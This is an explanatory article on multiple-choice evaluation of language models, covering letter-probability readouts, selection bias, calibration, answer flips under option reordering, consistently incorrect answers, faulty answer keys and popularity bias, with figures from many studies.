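# Confident wrong answers in language models: consistent errors, overconfidence and calibration on multiple-choice questions

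## How does a language model answer a multiple-choice question?

A language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large amount of text. Researchers test the knowledge of these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions because a single-letter answer is easy to mark. MMLU, one of the most widely used, covers 57 subjects and gives four options per question. An MMLU score measures knowledge only to the extent that the letter the model gives depends on the content of the options.

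In a constructed example, a tester asks a model four times which city is the capital of Australia. Each time, the tester moves every option to the next letter, and the option at D moves to A.

| Ordering | A | B | C | D | Model's letter | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | B | Sydney |
| 2 | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | C | Sydney |
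| 3 | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | Sydney | D | Sydney |
| 4 | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra | A | Sydney |

The model chooses the same wrong city every time, even though the city's letter changes. A question with this pattern of answers is consistently incorrect for that model. If the model were guessing at random, the chance that four independent guesses among four options would all land on the same wrong one is 3 × (1/4)⁴, or about 1.2%. Luck alone would therefore produce about a dozen such questions on a benchmark of 1,000. A model that produces many more is responding to something in the wrong options themselves.

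Other errors depend on the order of the options. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model, which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. The model answered A under all four rotations of the options, so it was right only when A was "heat". "Heat" still received a probability of 0.44 when A was "electrical" or "solar", against 0.56 for A, and 0.32 when A was "light", against 0.68 for A. In these three orderings, the model's preference for the letter A outweighed its considerable support for the right option.

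Selection bias is a model's preference for certain option letters or positions, regardless of the answers they contain. The model may favor the letter itself or its place in the list, and these are hard to tell apart in an ordinary prompt because A always comes first. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) sampled 1,000 MMLU questions so that each letter was the correct answer 250 times. On these questions, llama-30B, an early open model, picked A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Selection bias cannot by itself explain the Australian example, since the model chose Sydney whichever letter it was given.

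### From logits to a letter

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. After processing a prompt, it computes one number for every token in its vocabulary. This number is the token's logit, and a higher logit means a likelier continuation. A function called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all tokens. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is e ≈ 2.7 times as probable, whatever the two values are.

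To get an answer to a multiple-choice question, the tester writes out the question, then the options on lines that begin "A." to "D.", then the word "Answer:". The next token is the place where a letter would naturally stand. The tester looks up the logits of the four letters at that point and takes the highest. The model computes this in one pass and writes nothing. With invented logits, the first ordering of the Australian question might look like this:

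| Token | Logit | exp(logit) | Share of all tokens | Share of the four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (Canberra) | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.178 | 0.237 |
| B (Sydney) | 3.0 | 20.09 | 0.483 | 0.644 |
| C (Melbourne) | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.065 | 0.087 |
| D (Perth) | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.024 | 0.032 |
| All other tokens together | – | 10.40 | 0.250 | – |

The last column shows each letter's probability divided by 0.75, the combined probability of the four letters. This step, called renormalisation, gives the same result as applying the softmax to the four letter logits alone. It never changes which letter has the highest probability, but it makes the model appear more confident, here raising the top letter's probability from 0.483 to 0.644.

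Real models also leave a fair amount of probability outside the letters. In *Bits or permutations*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) found that Qwen3-0.6B put 78.7% of its probability on A to D, and the larger Qwen3-1.7B put 73.2% there. Whether the letter probabilities are renormalised can greatly change measured confidence. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) computed the expected calibration error (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) with both raw and renormalised probabilities for five small models. Over 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the two results differed by 0.149 on average. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B-Instruct on a sentiment benchmark, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. A published confidence figure for a multiple-choice test is therefore hard to interpret without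 knowing which kind of probability was used.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers first train a base model only to predict text, then post-train it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind people use as an assistant. *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2023) describes two main stages of post-training. Developers train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, then on pairs of responses of which people preferred one. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its prompt inside a chat template, a set of markers that divide the text into user and assistant turns, but experimenters do not always use one. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave instruction-tuned models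 their official template and the base model raw text. Khan and colleagues gave their two post-trained Qwen3 models a plain prompt with no template and read the probabilities of the answer letters. Letter probabilities from a plain prompt may not match those the same model would give in a chat.

He and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama models tended to give a letter straight away, while base Llama models put little probability on all the choice letters combined unless the prompt included worked examples. They therefore split a model's uncertainty into two factors, one for the format of the reply and one for the answer given that format. In the invented example above, Sydney's raw probability of 0.483 is the 0.75 chance that the reply opens with a letter times the 0.644 chance that such a letter is B. A low raw probability can therefore mean that the model was about to write a sentence,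 rather than that it was uncertain about the capital of Australia.

### When the model writes its answer

*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the letter readout, which ranks the options by probability, was attractive because base models followed instructions so poorly that their written completions were hard to interpret. An instruction-tuned model can write its answer, but that answer does not always match the most likely first token. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that the first token heavily misrepresented the written answers of the instruction-tuned models it tested, and that the letter readout showed more selection bias than the written answers did.

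*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni and colleagues, 2025) compared the letter readout with human judgments. Four annotators read 1,000 responses from eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and noted the final answer in each. When the prompt required a fixed answer format, the letter readout agreed with the annotators at a Cohen's kappa of 94.1 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, on which 100 is perfect). Without that requirement, kappa fell to 74.7. In one example, a question about deserts, the letter readout gives A, but the written reply concludes with C, the correct option. The reply begins with "A desert environment", so the readout may have picked up the English article.

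Chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, widens the gap because the answer letter comes only at the end. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested five small models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The models scored between 0.705 and 0.897 with ordinary prompts, but between 0.098 and 0.198 with a chain-of-thought prompt and a scorer that read only the first character of the reply. Guessing would earn 0.25. The first character usually belonged to a word such as "The" or "Let". Searching the same replies for phrases like "Final answer" recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy on average.

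A recorded wrong answer may therefore be the scorer's error. But this particular fault is unlikely to produce a result like the Australian example. A scorer that mistakes an "A" at the start of a response for a choice will record A whichever option is listed there, so the recorded option will change when the options are reordered.

Despite its defects, the letter readout remains common in research on option order, partly because it takes little compute and gives the same result each time the tester repeats a prompt. It requires access to the probabilities, and Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) note in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* that most closed commercial models do not provide them. The evidence from letter probabilities therefore comes mainly from models with published weights. Ok and colleagues tested 41 such models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

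### Three things called confidence

*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts methods for estimating a model's confidence without extra training by whether they use probability, consistency or the model's own words.

The probability of the chosen option is the number already worked out above, 0.644 for Sydney after renormalisation.

Repetition is how often a model gives the same answer when the tester asks a question again. The tester can do this in two ways, which measure different things. The first is to keep the prompt unchanged and let the model pick its tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls a wrong answer that keeps returning under this random sampling a self-consistent error. The second is to reorder the options and take the most likely letter each time. In the constructed example, random draws among the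 four letters in the first ordering would produce Sydney about 64 times in 100, whereas Sydney has the most likely letter in all four orderings.

Stated confidence is what the model writes when the tester asks how sure it is, for example "90%". *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduces a related measure called P(True). The tester shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and records the probability of "True". Both measures come from asking the model about its confidence, but P(True) is a token probability rather than a number the model writes.

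These signals can disagree on a single question. Under each ordering, the model picks the option with the highest probability, and with four options a little over 0.25 can be enough. Suppose Sydney had received probabilities of 0.31, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.31 in the four orderings, with every other option lower each time. The model would choose Sydney every time at a probability of about 0.3, and it could still write "95%" when asked for its confidence. In an example from Abdallah and colleagues, DeepSeek-V2-Lite chooses Marguerite of Valois over the correct and less famous Marie de' Medici at a probability of 0.276. They print that question in only one ordering, so it is unknown whether the model would make the same error in the others.

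Karmakar and Chatterjee found the same disagreement across many questions on MMLU-Pro, a harder test with ten options. They collected both a stated confidence and a letter probability for each question from five models. The models' accuracy ranged from 16% to 29%. Their stated confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above their letter probability, and 60 to 78 points above their accuracy. On easier benchmarks, the two measures had similar calibration errors, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated.

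Ghosh and colleagues tested models on open-ended factual and mathematical questions. They found almost no correlation (0.086) between stated confidence and two other signals, agreement among sampled answers and a classifier trained on the model's internal activations. Of 15,000 stated confidences between 0 and 100, 13,121 were 90 or higher. Yet when the same models could either answer or pass, gaining one point for a right answer and losing two for a wrong one, they passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or higher.

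Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, report better results for stated confidence. On 100 trivia questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones very well, and much better than agreement with three extra samples did. This is compatible with the inflated numbers on MMLU-Pro, because scores can be higher for right answers than for wrong ones and still be far too high throughout. All three samples agreed with four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. Seventeen errors are too few to give a reliable rate, but they show that an answer can be wrong even when all the samples agree. Researchers have not settled which signal is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier comparisons that reached opposite conclusions, and reports that the conclusion can change with the method of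 measurement even when the answers stay the same.

### Two meanings of "calibration"

In the older and more general sense, calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. If a well-calibrated model gives many answers with a confidence of 0.8, 80% of them are right. Kadavath and colleagues use the word this way, and from here on "calibration" alone has this meaning. Calibration is a property of a group of answers, so whether a single answer given at 0.8 is right or wrong doesn't show that the 0.8 was a mistake.

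Papers on option order often also use "calibration" to mean adjusting a model's output so that a preference for certain letters no longer decides the answer. Ok and colleagues compare several methods, including "batch calibration". Their variant of it divides each letter's probability by that letter's average over a sample of questions. Below, "prior correction" means dividing letter probabilities by an estimate of the model's letter preference. Other methods, called aggregation, combine the answers from several orderings of the options.

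A model can be well calibrated and still have selection bias, and removing that bias doesn't guarantee good calibration. Suppose a model answers A to every question with confidence just above 0.25, on a benchmark where a quarter of the correct answers are A. Its calibration is almost perfect, but its selection bias is total. Correcting for the model's prior over option letters could remove that bias completely and still leave a model that assigns 0.9 confidence to answers that are right only half the time.

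## When is a wrong answer consistently incorrect, and how common is that?

The Australian example used the four rotations, or cyclic orderings, of its four options. A question with K options has K rotations. If the options are numbered from 0 to K − 1, rotation s puts option j at position (j + s) mod K, so each option appears once at each letter over the K rotations. After each run, the tester looks up the text at the chosen letter, then compares the texts rather than the letters across runs.

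The table shows four ways a model might answer the Australian question under the four orderings printed earlier.

| Behaviour | Ordering 1 | Ordering 2 | Ordering 3 | Ordering 4 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the letter A | A: Canberra | A: Perth | A: Melbourne | A: Sydney | Flip |
| Always Sydney | B: Sydney | C: Sydney | D: Sydney | A: Sydney | Consistently incorrect |
| Always Canberra | A: Canberra | B: Canberra | C: Canberra | D: Canberra | Consistently correct |
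| Sydney or Melbourne | B: Sydney | C: Sydney | A: Melbourne | A: Sydney | Flip |

A model that always answers A looks perfectly consistent to a tester who compares letters, but it has named four different cities. In the fourth row, the model never picks Canberra, but the question still counts as a flip because the model switches between two wrong cities. Many experimenters record only whether each answer was right, so they can't distinguish the second row from the fourth.

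Ok and colleagues sort questions into these three classes, under the names stable-correct, stable-wrong and flipping. Every question falls into exactly one of them, so:

consistently correct share + consistently incorrect share + flip rate = 1

Measuring the flip rate doesn't require an answer key, but sorting the remaining questions into consistently correct and consistently incorrect does. If the flip rate falls, at least one of those two shares must rise, and the flip rate alone doesn't show which.

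### The flip cap

Accuracy limits how many questions can flip. Let A be the accuracy averaged over all questions and all K rotations. A consistently incorrect question adds K wrong answers to the total and a consistently correct one adds none. A flipping question adds at least one, because the model chose at least two different options and only one option is right. It can add as many as K, as in the last row of the table. Write W for the consistently incorrect share, F for the flip rate, and w for the average share of wrong answers on flipping questions. Then:

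1 − A = W + wF, with w between 1/K and 1

Since W cannot be negative, F/K can be at most 1 − A, which gives the flip cap:

F ≤ K(1 − A)

With four options and 90% accuracy, at most 40% of questions can flip. At 75% accuracy or below, this limit reaches 100% and no longer constrains how many can flip.

The same equation gives a range for the share of consistently incorrect questions:

1 − A − F ≤ W ≤ 1 − A − F/K

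If a model scores 90% on four-option questions across four orderings and flips on 10% of the questions, the consistently incorrect share could be anywhere from 0 to 7.5%. It is 0 if every error falls on a question where the model switches between wrong options. It is 7.5% if each flipping question is wrong in only one ordering and the remaining errors come from questions where the model repeats a single wrong answer. Accuracy and flip rate together don't determine the share, so a tester has to count the consistently incorrect questions directly.

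A model's benchmark accuracy can differ by at most the flip rate F between any two rotations, because only questions that flip can change between right and wrong.

### More orderings, fewer stable answers

Four options have 24 possible orderings, and the rotations are only four of them. A question that does not flip across the rotations may still flip in one of the other 20 orderings, so the flip rate over rotations is a lower bound on the rate for all 24, and the number of consistently incorrect questions over rotations is an upper bound on the number for all 24.

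Ok and colleagues measured the gap by running eight models on four benchmarks under all 24 orderings. The average flip rate was 37.7% over the four rotations and 47.2% over the full set, so the share of stable questions, right and wrong together, fell from 62.3% to 52.8%. For six of the models, the rotations detected 76.9% of the questions that changed between right and wrong anywhere in the 24 orderings. Using only the rotations hardly affects comparisons between models, since the two flip rates rank the pairs of model and benchmark almost identically. It does affect claims about a single question, because about one in ten questions that were stable over the rotations flipped under another, equally balanced set of four orderings.

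Part of the reason may be that a rotation changes each option's letter but keeps most neighbouring options together. In the Australian example, Melbourne follows Sydney in every ordering except the third, where the list wraps round. The surrounding options can affect the answer. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) describes a test on questions with 20 options, where the model had in effect ruled out all but three when judging the options one at a time. The experimenters left those three in place and shuffled only the others. This changed 15.3% of the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, compared with 17.8% for a full shuffle. For Gemma 4 12B, the figures were 6.0% and 11.0%. A bias toward the three candidates' letters can't explain the changes from the partial shuffle, since those letters stayed the same.

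Running every ordering is practical for three or four options but not for ten, which have more than 3.6 million orderings. *Can Model Uncertainty Function as a Proxy for Multiple-Choice Question Item Difficulty?* (Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim, 2024) is an early example. It tested four open models on 451 three-option questions from a biopsychology course, using all six orderings of each question. The paper recorded how often the model chose each option, which gives a graded score instead of three classes. A question is consistently incorrect when a wrong option scores 6 out of 6. The paper used the score to measure the model's uncertainty, because answers that stay the same when the options are reordered are more often right. That is true on average, but the measure would count a consistently incorrect question as complete certainty.

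A tester can also relax the rule and count a question when the model picks the same wrong option in most orderings. Four random guesses among four options will pick the same wrong one at least three times about 15% of the time, compared with the 1.2% worked out earlier for all four. The relaxed count therefore needs a much larger allowance for guessing.

### Repeating a question without reordering it

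*Too Consistent to Detect* gives a formal test for self-consistent errors, which repeat when the model is asked the same question again with the same prompt. The model first produces a greedy answer by taking the most likely token at every step. It then answers the question 15 more times with random sampling at temperature 0.5. A second program counts two answers as equivalent if each implies the other. A wrong greedy answer is a self-consistent error if all 15 samples are equivalent to it, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

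Temperature matters because it divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 doubles every difference between logits, which favours the leading answer. In the first ordering of the Australian example, Sydney had 0.644 of the probability shared among the four letters. At a temperature of 0.5 that share rises to 0.865, and 15 draws would all give Sydney about 11% of the time (0.865¹⁵). At a temperature of 1 they would do so about once in 700 attempts. The question is consistently incorrect, but the error would usually fail a test that requires all 15 sampled letters to match.

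If a model puts 99% of its probability on the letter A whatever A contains, and A holds a wrong option, the model will almost certainly choose that option in at least 14 of 15 samples. Rotating the options puts a different one at A, so the model's answer changes. Sampling from one ordering measures how concentrated the model's probability is for that prompt, but the concentration may come from the letter, the position or the text. Only reordering the options can show whether it comes from the text.

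*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) reports that reproductions of a model called Jev gave nearly the same answers each time when the options stayed in a fixed order, but gave several different wrong answers to the same question when the order changed. Over eight presentations, one model failed 1,079 questions at least once and chose 1,676 distinct wrong options across them, so at least 597 were a second or later wrong option for the same question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) also attributes part of the agreement among repeated answers on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, to letter position.

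*Too Consistent to Detect* covers written answers to science and trivia questions from nine instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly and so made up a growing share of the total. Larger models might keep the same false beliefs while making fewer random mistakes. They might also concentrate more probability on whatever they answer, which would turn some inconsistent errors into self-consistent ones and hide a drop in the errors that were already self-consistent. Error counts at different model sizes can't distinguish between these two explanations. The models also date from 2024, and the test never changed the order of any options, so the trend may not carry over to consistently incorrect answers.

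### How often answers flip

The broadest evidence on reordering comes from Ok and colleagues, who ran 41 open models on 12 benchmarks, though not every model on every benchmark. The more accurate a model was on a benchmark, the less often it flipped, with a rank correlation of −0.95 between accuracy and flip rate (−1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites).

The flip cap alone could produce some of this correlation, since a very accurate model makes too few errors to flip often. Ok and colleagues therefore looked separately at four-option benchmarks on which the model scored 75% or less, where the cap has no effect. The correlation there was still −0.88. It also stayed strong when they measured accuracy on one set of questions and flips on another.

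Flips were most common where the model's top two options had similar probabilities. Ok and colleagues found that the gap between these options was smaller on a flipping question than on a consistently correct one about 88% of the time, but smaller than on a consistently incorrect one only about 70% of the time. The gap therefore tends to be smaller on consistently incorrect questions than on consistently correct ones.

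None of this shows how large the consistently incorrect share is. In their main comparison of methods for reducing option-order effects, Ok and colleagues report only how much each method changes that share relative to the uncorrected model. A strong correlation between accuracy and flip rate doesn't reveal the share either. Errors and flips both decrease in number as models improve, so the share of errors that repeat could rise or fall.

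Overall accuracy can stay almost the same even when many individual answers change between right and wrong. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) includes a control in which Qwen3-8B answered 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions before and after one random reshuffle of the options. Accuracy went from 42.2% to 41.9%, but 29.9% of the right answers became wrong and 21.3% of the wrong answers became right. Together, these changes affected about a quarter of the questions. The model got about another 45% wrong both times, but it may have chosen different wrong options on many of them, since each question has up to nine.

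### Reasoning models on the law school test

Models that write out a long chain of reasoning before answering appear much less sensitive to the order of the options, at least on a test where they get nearly every question right. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (Ku, 2026) tested eight such models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 1,037 five-option questions from past Law School Admission Tests (LSATs), once with the options in their original order and once with them shuffled. Shuffling did not significantly change any model's accuracy.

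The table gives Ku's results for five of the models. The last column can be calculated from the rest of the data. For example, GPT-5 made 12 errors in the original order and answered two of those questions correctly after the shuffle, so it got ten wrong both times.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, shuffled | Changed between right and wrong | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.8% | 98.7% | 5 | 10 |
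| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.7% | 97.4% | 25 | 13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.2% | 97.0% | 32 | 14 |
| QwQ-32B | 93.2% | 93.2% | 64 | about 39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B | 56.7% | 57.5% | 308 | 291 |

The smallest model's score stayed steady while nearly 30% of its answers changed between right and wrong, the same pattern as Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro. For GPT-5, half a percent of answers changed. Most of GPT-5's few wrong answers stayed wrong after the shuffle, but the numbers in the last column are upper limits on how many questions were consistently incorrect. Ku counted only changes in correctness, so a model that moved from one wrong option to another is counted as wrong both times. One shuffle is also a weaker test than five rotations.

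Ku then asked each question five times, without reordering. The six larger models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 95% of the questions, and the two small ones did so on 35% and 45%. Ku concludes that the larger models' errors are deterministic, and that they typically choose the same wrong answer five times out of five. The figures support this only in part. GPT-5 got 28 questions wrong on its first attempt, and a majority vote over the five answers corrected 18 of them. A vote can't correct an error that is repeated all five times, so GPT-5's answers must have varied on at least those 18 questions. Across the five most accurate models, voting corrected 68 of 142 first-attempt errors. The errors that remained were more consistent, but a single wrong answer from one of these models was about as likely to be corrected by voting as not.

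Across these repeats, GPT-5 gave at least two different answers to about 75 of the 1,037 questions even though the prompt was unchanged, so some of the handful of changes after the shuffle could also have been ordinary variation between runs.

### Closed models

Ok and colleagues had the same problem with three closed GPT models, which can give different answers to an identical prompt. They asked each model 535 MMLU questions under the four rotations, requesting a one-letter reply. They also repeated the first ordering to see how often the answer changed without any reordering. Because the flip rate compares four answers and a repeat compares only two, the fair comparison is between two calls with the same ordering and two calls with different orderings.

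| Model | Flip rate over four rotations | Answer changed, same ordering | Answer changed, different ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Of these three models, only gpt-6-luna changed its answers more often after reordering than after repetition by a margin that sampling error is unlikely to explain. For the other two, most or all of the measured flip rate could be random variation between calls. Ok and colleagues therefore keep these three models separate from the open ones, whose answers they could read without random sampling.

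At any given accuracy, a lower flip rate raises the minimum share of a model's errors that repeat. Suppose a model had gpt-6.1-sol's flip rate of 3.6% and an accuracy of 90%, a figure chosen only for illustration. By the range derived above, it would be consistently incorrect on between 6.4% and 9.1% of questions, so at least 64% of its wrong answers would come from questions on which it made the same mistake under all four rotations.

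### A direct count on finance questions

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted repeated errors directly in two recent closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They drew 200 questions from each of four finance datasets, three of them multiple-choice and one requiring a calculated number. For each question, they made three variants of up to ten kinds of change, including reordering the options, renaming the letters, paraphrasing the question, translating it and adding irrelevant text. They then scored how well the answers to the original question and its variants agreed, from 0 to 1, using entropy, a measure of how spread out the answers are. An error counted as highly consistent if its score was at least 0.8.

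Of 23,170 observations, 2,014 were wrong, and 1,213 of those errors (60%) were highly consistent. On the three multiple-choice datasets, 942 of 1,687 errors (56%) were highly consistent. These highly consistent errors made up between 3.8% and 5.4% of all observations on those datasets.

The overall rate of consistent errors falls from 7.2% to 5.05% as the threshold rises from 0.50 to 1.00. Zhang and colleagues argue from this that the result doesn't depend on the threshold, but the evidence is weaker than it seems because four answers can split in only a few ways. If the score is one minus the entropy divided by its maximum for four answers, a three-to-one split scores 0.59 and the next possible score is 1. Raising the threshold from 0.6 to 1.00 would then change almost nothing, however the models answered. Comparing the two ends of the range is more informative, and there requiring unanimity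 removes about 30% of the cases counted at a threshold of 0.50.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 77.7% of the highly consistent errors were identical in every variant. The same proportion came from the multiple-choice datasets (942 of 1,213), so the figure may reflect which answers were given as letters more than how stable the models' answers were. For reordered options, the rate was 100%. This fits the definition of consistently incorrect, which covers the original order and three random reorderings, only if they translated the letters back into option texts before comparing them.

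The 56% figure comes closest to answering the question for current models, but it pools ten kinds of change, and the 23,170 observations repeatedly use the same 800 questions. It applies to two models on professional finance exams, where both were right more than 90% of the time. The proportion could be quite different on harder or easier material. Within this experiment, it ranged from 48% of errors on the entry-level analyst exam to 60% on the exam for market technicians.

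## Why does a model settle on the same wrong option?

Some of the errors counted above may be correct answers. If the answer key for the Australian question wrongly listed Sydney, a model that chose Canberra under all four orderings would count as consistently incorrect. Other proposed causes lie in the model or the test format. The wrong option may be more famous than the right one, the model may fail to use information it has learned, it may not have learned the answer, or it may have to choose an option when it would otherwise decline to answer. Each explanation has some experimental support. But none of the experiments below started with questions that a model had consistently got wrong across orderings, so it is still unknown how much each cause contributes to these errors.

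### Wrong answer keys

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU questions are faulty. There are several kinds of fault, and they affect a count of consistently wrong answers differently.

| Fault | Effect on the count |
|---|---|
| Wrong key | A model that always picks the right option looks consistently incorrect |
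| More than one correct option | A model that always picks a correct option other than the keyed one looks consistently incorrect |
| No correct option | A model that always picks the same option looks consistently incorrect, unless that option is the keyed one |
| Unclear question or options | Depends on how the model reads the question |

The faults are spread very unevenly across subjects. In virology, 57% of the checked questions had a fault, and about 30% had a wrong answer key. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scored 60% on all the virology questions and 91% on those without faults.

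Even a few wrong answer keys can matter when a model makes few real mistakes. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 1,000 keys are wrong, and a model reliably finds the right option on 90% of questions. About 18 of its correct answers will look like consistent errors. If it also makes 30 real consistent errors, wrong keys account for 18 of the 48 recorded, or 38%. For a stronger model that is reliably right on 95% of questions and makes only five real consistent errors, they account for 19 of 24, or 79%. The highly consistent errors that Zhang and colleagues counted made up 3.8% to 5.4% of observations on the finance exams, so if even 2% of those exams' keys were wrong, that would explain a large part of these errors.

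A wrong answer key can also hide a model's error, because a model that has memorised the key will consistently be marked correct on that question. Gema and colleagues found that models scored at least as well on faulty questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, and they suggest that the models had memorised parts of the benchmark.

### Popular wrong options

A model may prefer an option because its name appears often in the training text. Abdallah and colleagues tested this idea with PopMCQ, a benchmark of 12,210 factual questions from four existing datasets. They had GPT-4o generate 20 wrong answers to each question and measured the popularity of every answer by its Wikipedia page views. They then used fixed rules to build six versions of each question and tested 22 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on them, using the letter readout.

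| Version | Wrong options | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Three chosen at random | 42.5% |
| Popular trap | The three most popular, all more popular than the right answer | 43.8% |
| Gradient | Three at descending levels of popularity, all above the right answer | 42.4% |
| Direct contest | The most popular, plus two of medium popularity | 40.1% |
| Reverse control | Three less popular than the right answer | 43.3% |
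| None of the above | One very popular and two unpopular; "None of the above" is correct | 14.5% |

Abdallah and colleagues emphasise a correlation of −0.89 between answering correctly and choosing a popular option. It comes from one model, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, on the popular-trap version of one dataset, MuSiQue, whose questions require combining several facts. In this version, the right answer to each question is always the least popular option. If every right answer were also less popular than every wrong option across the whole dataset, random guessing alone would produce a correlation of about −0.75.

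The 66% figure for popular but wrong choices comes from the same model and version. It is the share of questions on which the model chose one of the two most popular options, and guessing would give 50%. The model was wrong on 68.9% of the questions, so nearly all its errors seem to have gone to two of the three wrong options. On EntityQuestions, another of the datasets, the same proportion lies between 94% and 97% of errors for all 22 models. These include Gemma-3-1b, which got 24.8% of the questions right, about what guessing would score, yet only two-thirds of random errors would go to the top two. The uniformity may therefore come from the measure itself, for example if the three wrong options often tie for popularity, rather than from a strong tendency to choose famous names.

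In the reverse control, the correlation for DeepSeek-V2-Lite changes to +0.19. This reversal also follows partly from the design, since the right answer is now supposed to be the most popular option. The control is weaker than it sounds, because the experimenters used the baseline version of a question when it lacked three less popular candidates. On MuSiQue, the options that models chose were on average slightly more popular than the right answers, which would be impossible if the right answer were always the most popular.

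Accuracy is a better test because every version except "None of the above" has the same questions and right answers. Average accuracy across the 22 models is almost identical in the popular trap and the reverse control. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that very famous names may be easier to rule out when they have little to do with the question. They also report that 29% of the errors in the popular trap were on questions the same model got right in the reverse control, which they take as evidence that the model knew the answer. Since average accuracy barely differed, the models must also have got a similar number of questions right in the popular trap but wrong in the reverse control.

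Larger closed models provide better evidence that popularity causes errors. On MuSiQue, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 67.3% in the reverse control and 58.7% in the popular trap, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.6% and 55.4%, so swapping the wrong options lowered each model's accuracy by about nine points. The popular options might also have been more plausible, but GPT-4o's plausibility ratings correlated only weakly with popularity (about 0.2). The experiment scored each version with the options in a single order, so it doesn't show whether a model would choose the same famous name in every order.

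Abdallah and colleagues also propose a correction, PopDebias. It multiplies each option's probability by

1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity in the question)

and then renormalises the results. A small regression model, fitted on 10% of the questions with their answers, estimates b for each new question. In one worked example, b is 0.732. The most popular option starts with a probability of 0.40 and the right answer, with 0.38 of its popularity, starts at 0.20. Their weights are 0.268 and 0.722, so their products are 0.107 and 0.144, and the right answer wins. A last step moves all the probabilities closer together without changing their order, which lowers the model's confidence.

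PopDebias raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 75.8% in the popular trap, but only from 43.3% to 45.8% in the reverse control. The large gain is weak evidence that popularity had caused the models' errors, because a program that ignored the question and always picked the least popular option would score 100% in the popular trap. Falcon-7B rose from 26.5%, which is close to guessing, to 76.2%, and most of that gain is unlikely to come from knowledge it already had.

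### Wrong answers to questions the model can answer

Abdallah and colleagues also asked five models the MuSiQue questions without any options. In 1,529 cases a model gave the right answer, but when given the options in the popular trap, it chose the right one in only 52% of those cases. There is no matching figure for random wrong options, so the popularity of the wrong options may not be the reason for these errors.

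Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, studied such errors on trivia questions with short written answers. They counted the model as knowing an answer if it gave the correct text in one greedy run and in five random samples at temperature 0.5. They then put a short introduction before each question the model could answer and took its greedy answer again, counting a wrong answer as an error despite knowledge. One introduction imitates a child asking for help with a school project. The other contains deliberate spelling mistakes and describes two students, Alice and Bob, taking a test that Bob only needs to pass.

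The experimenters measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, that token's lead over the second most likely token, and how much sampled answers varied in meaning. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer counted as certain. The threshold for certainty can be low. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child's introduction, it was a probability of 0.5.

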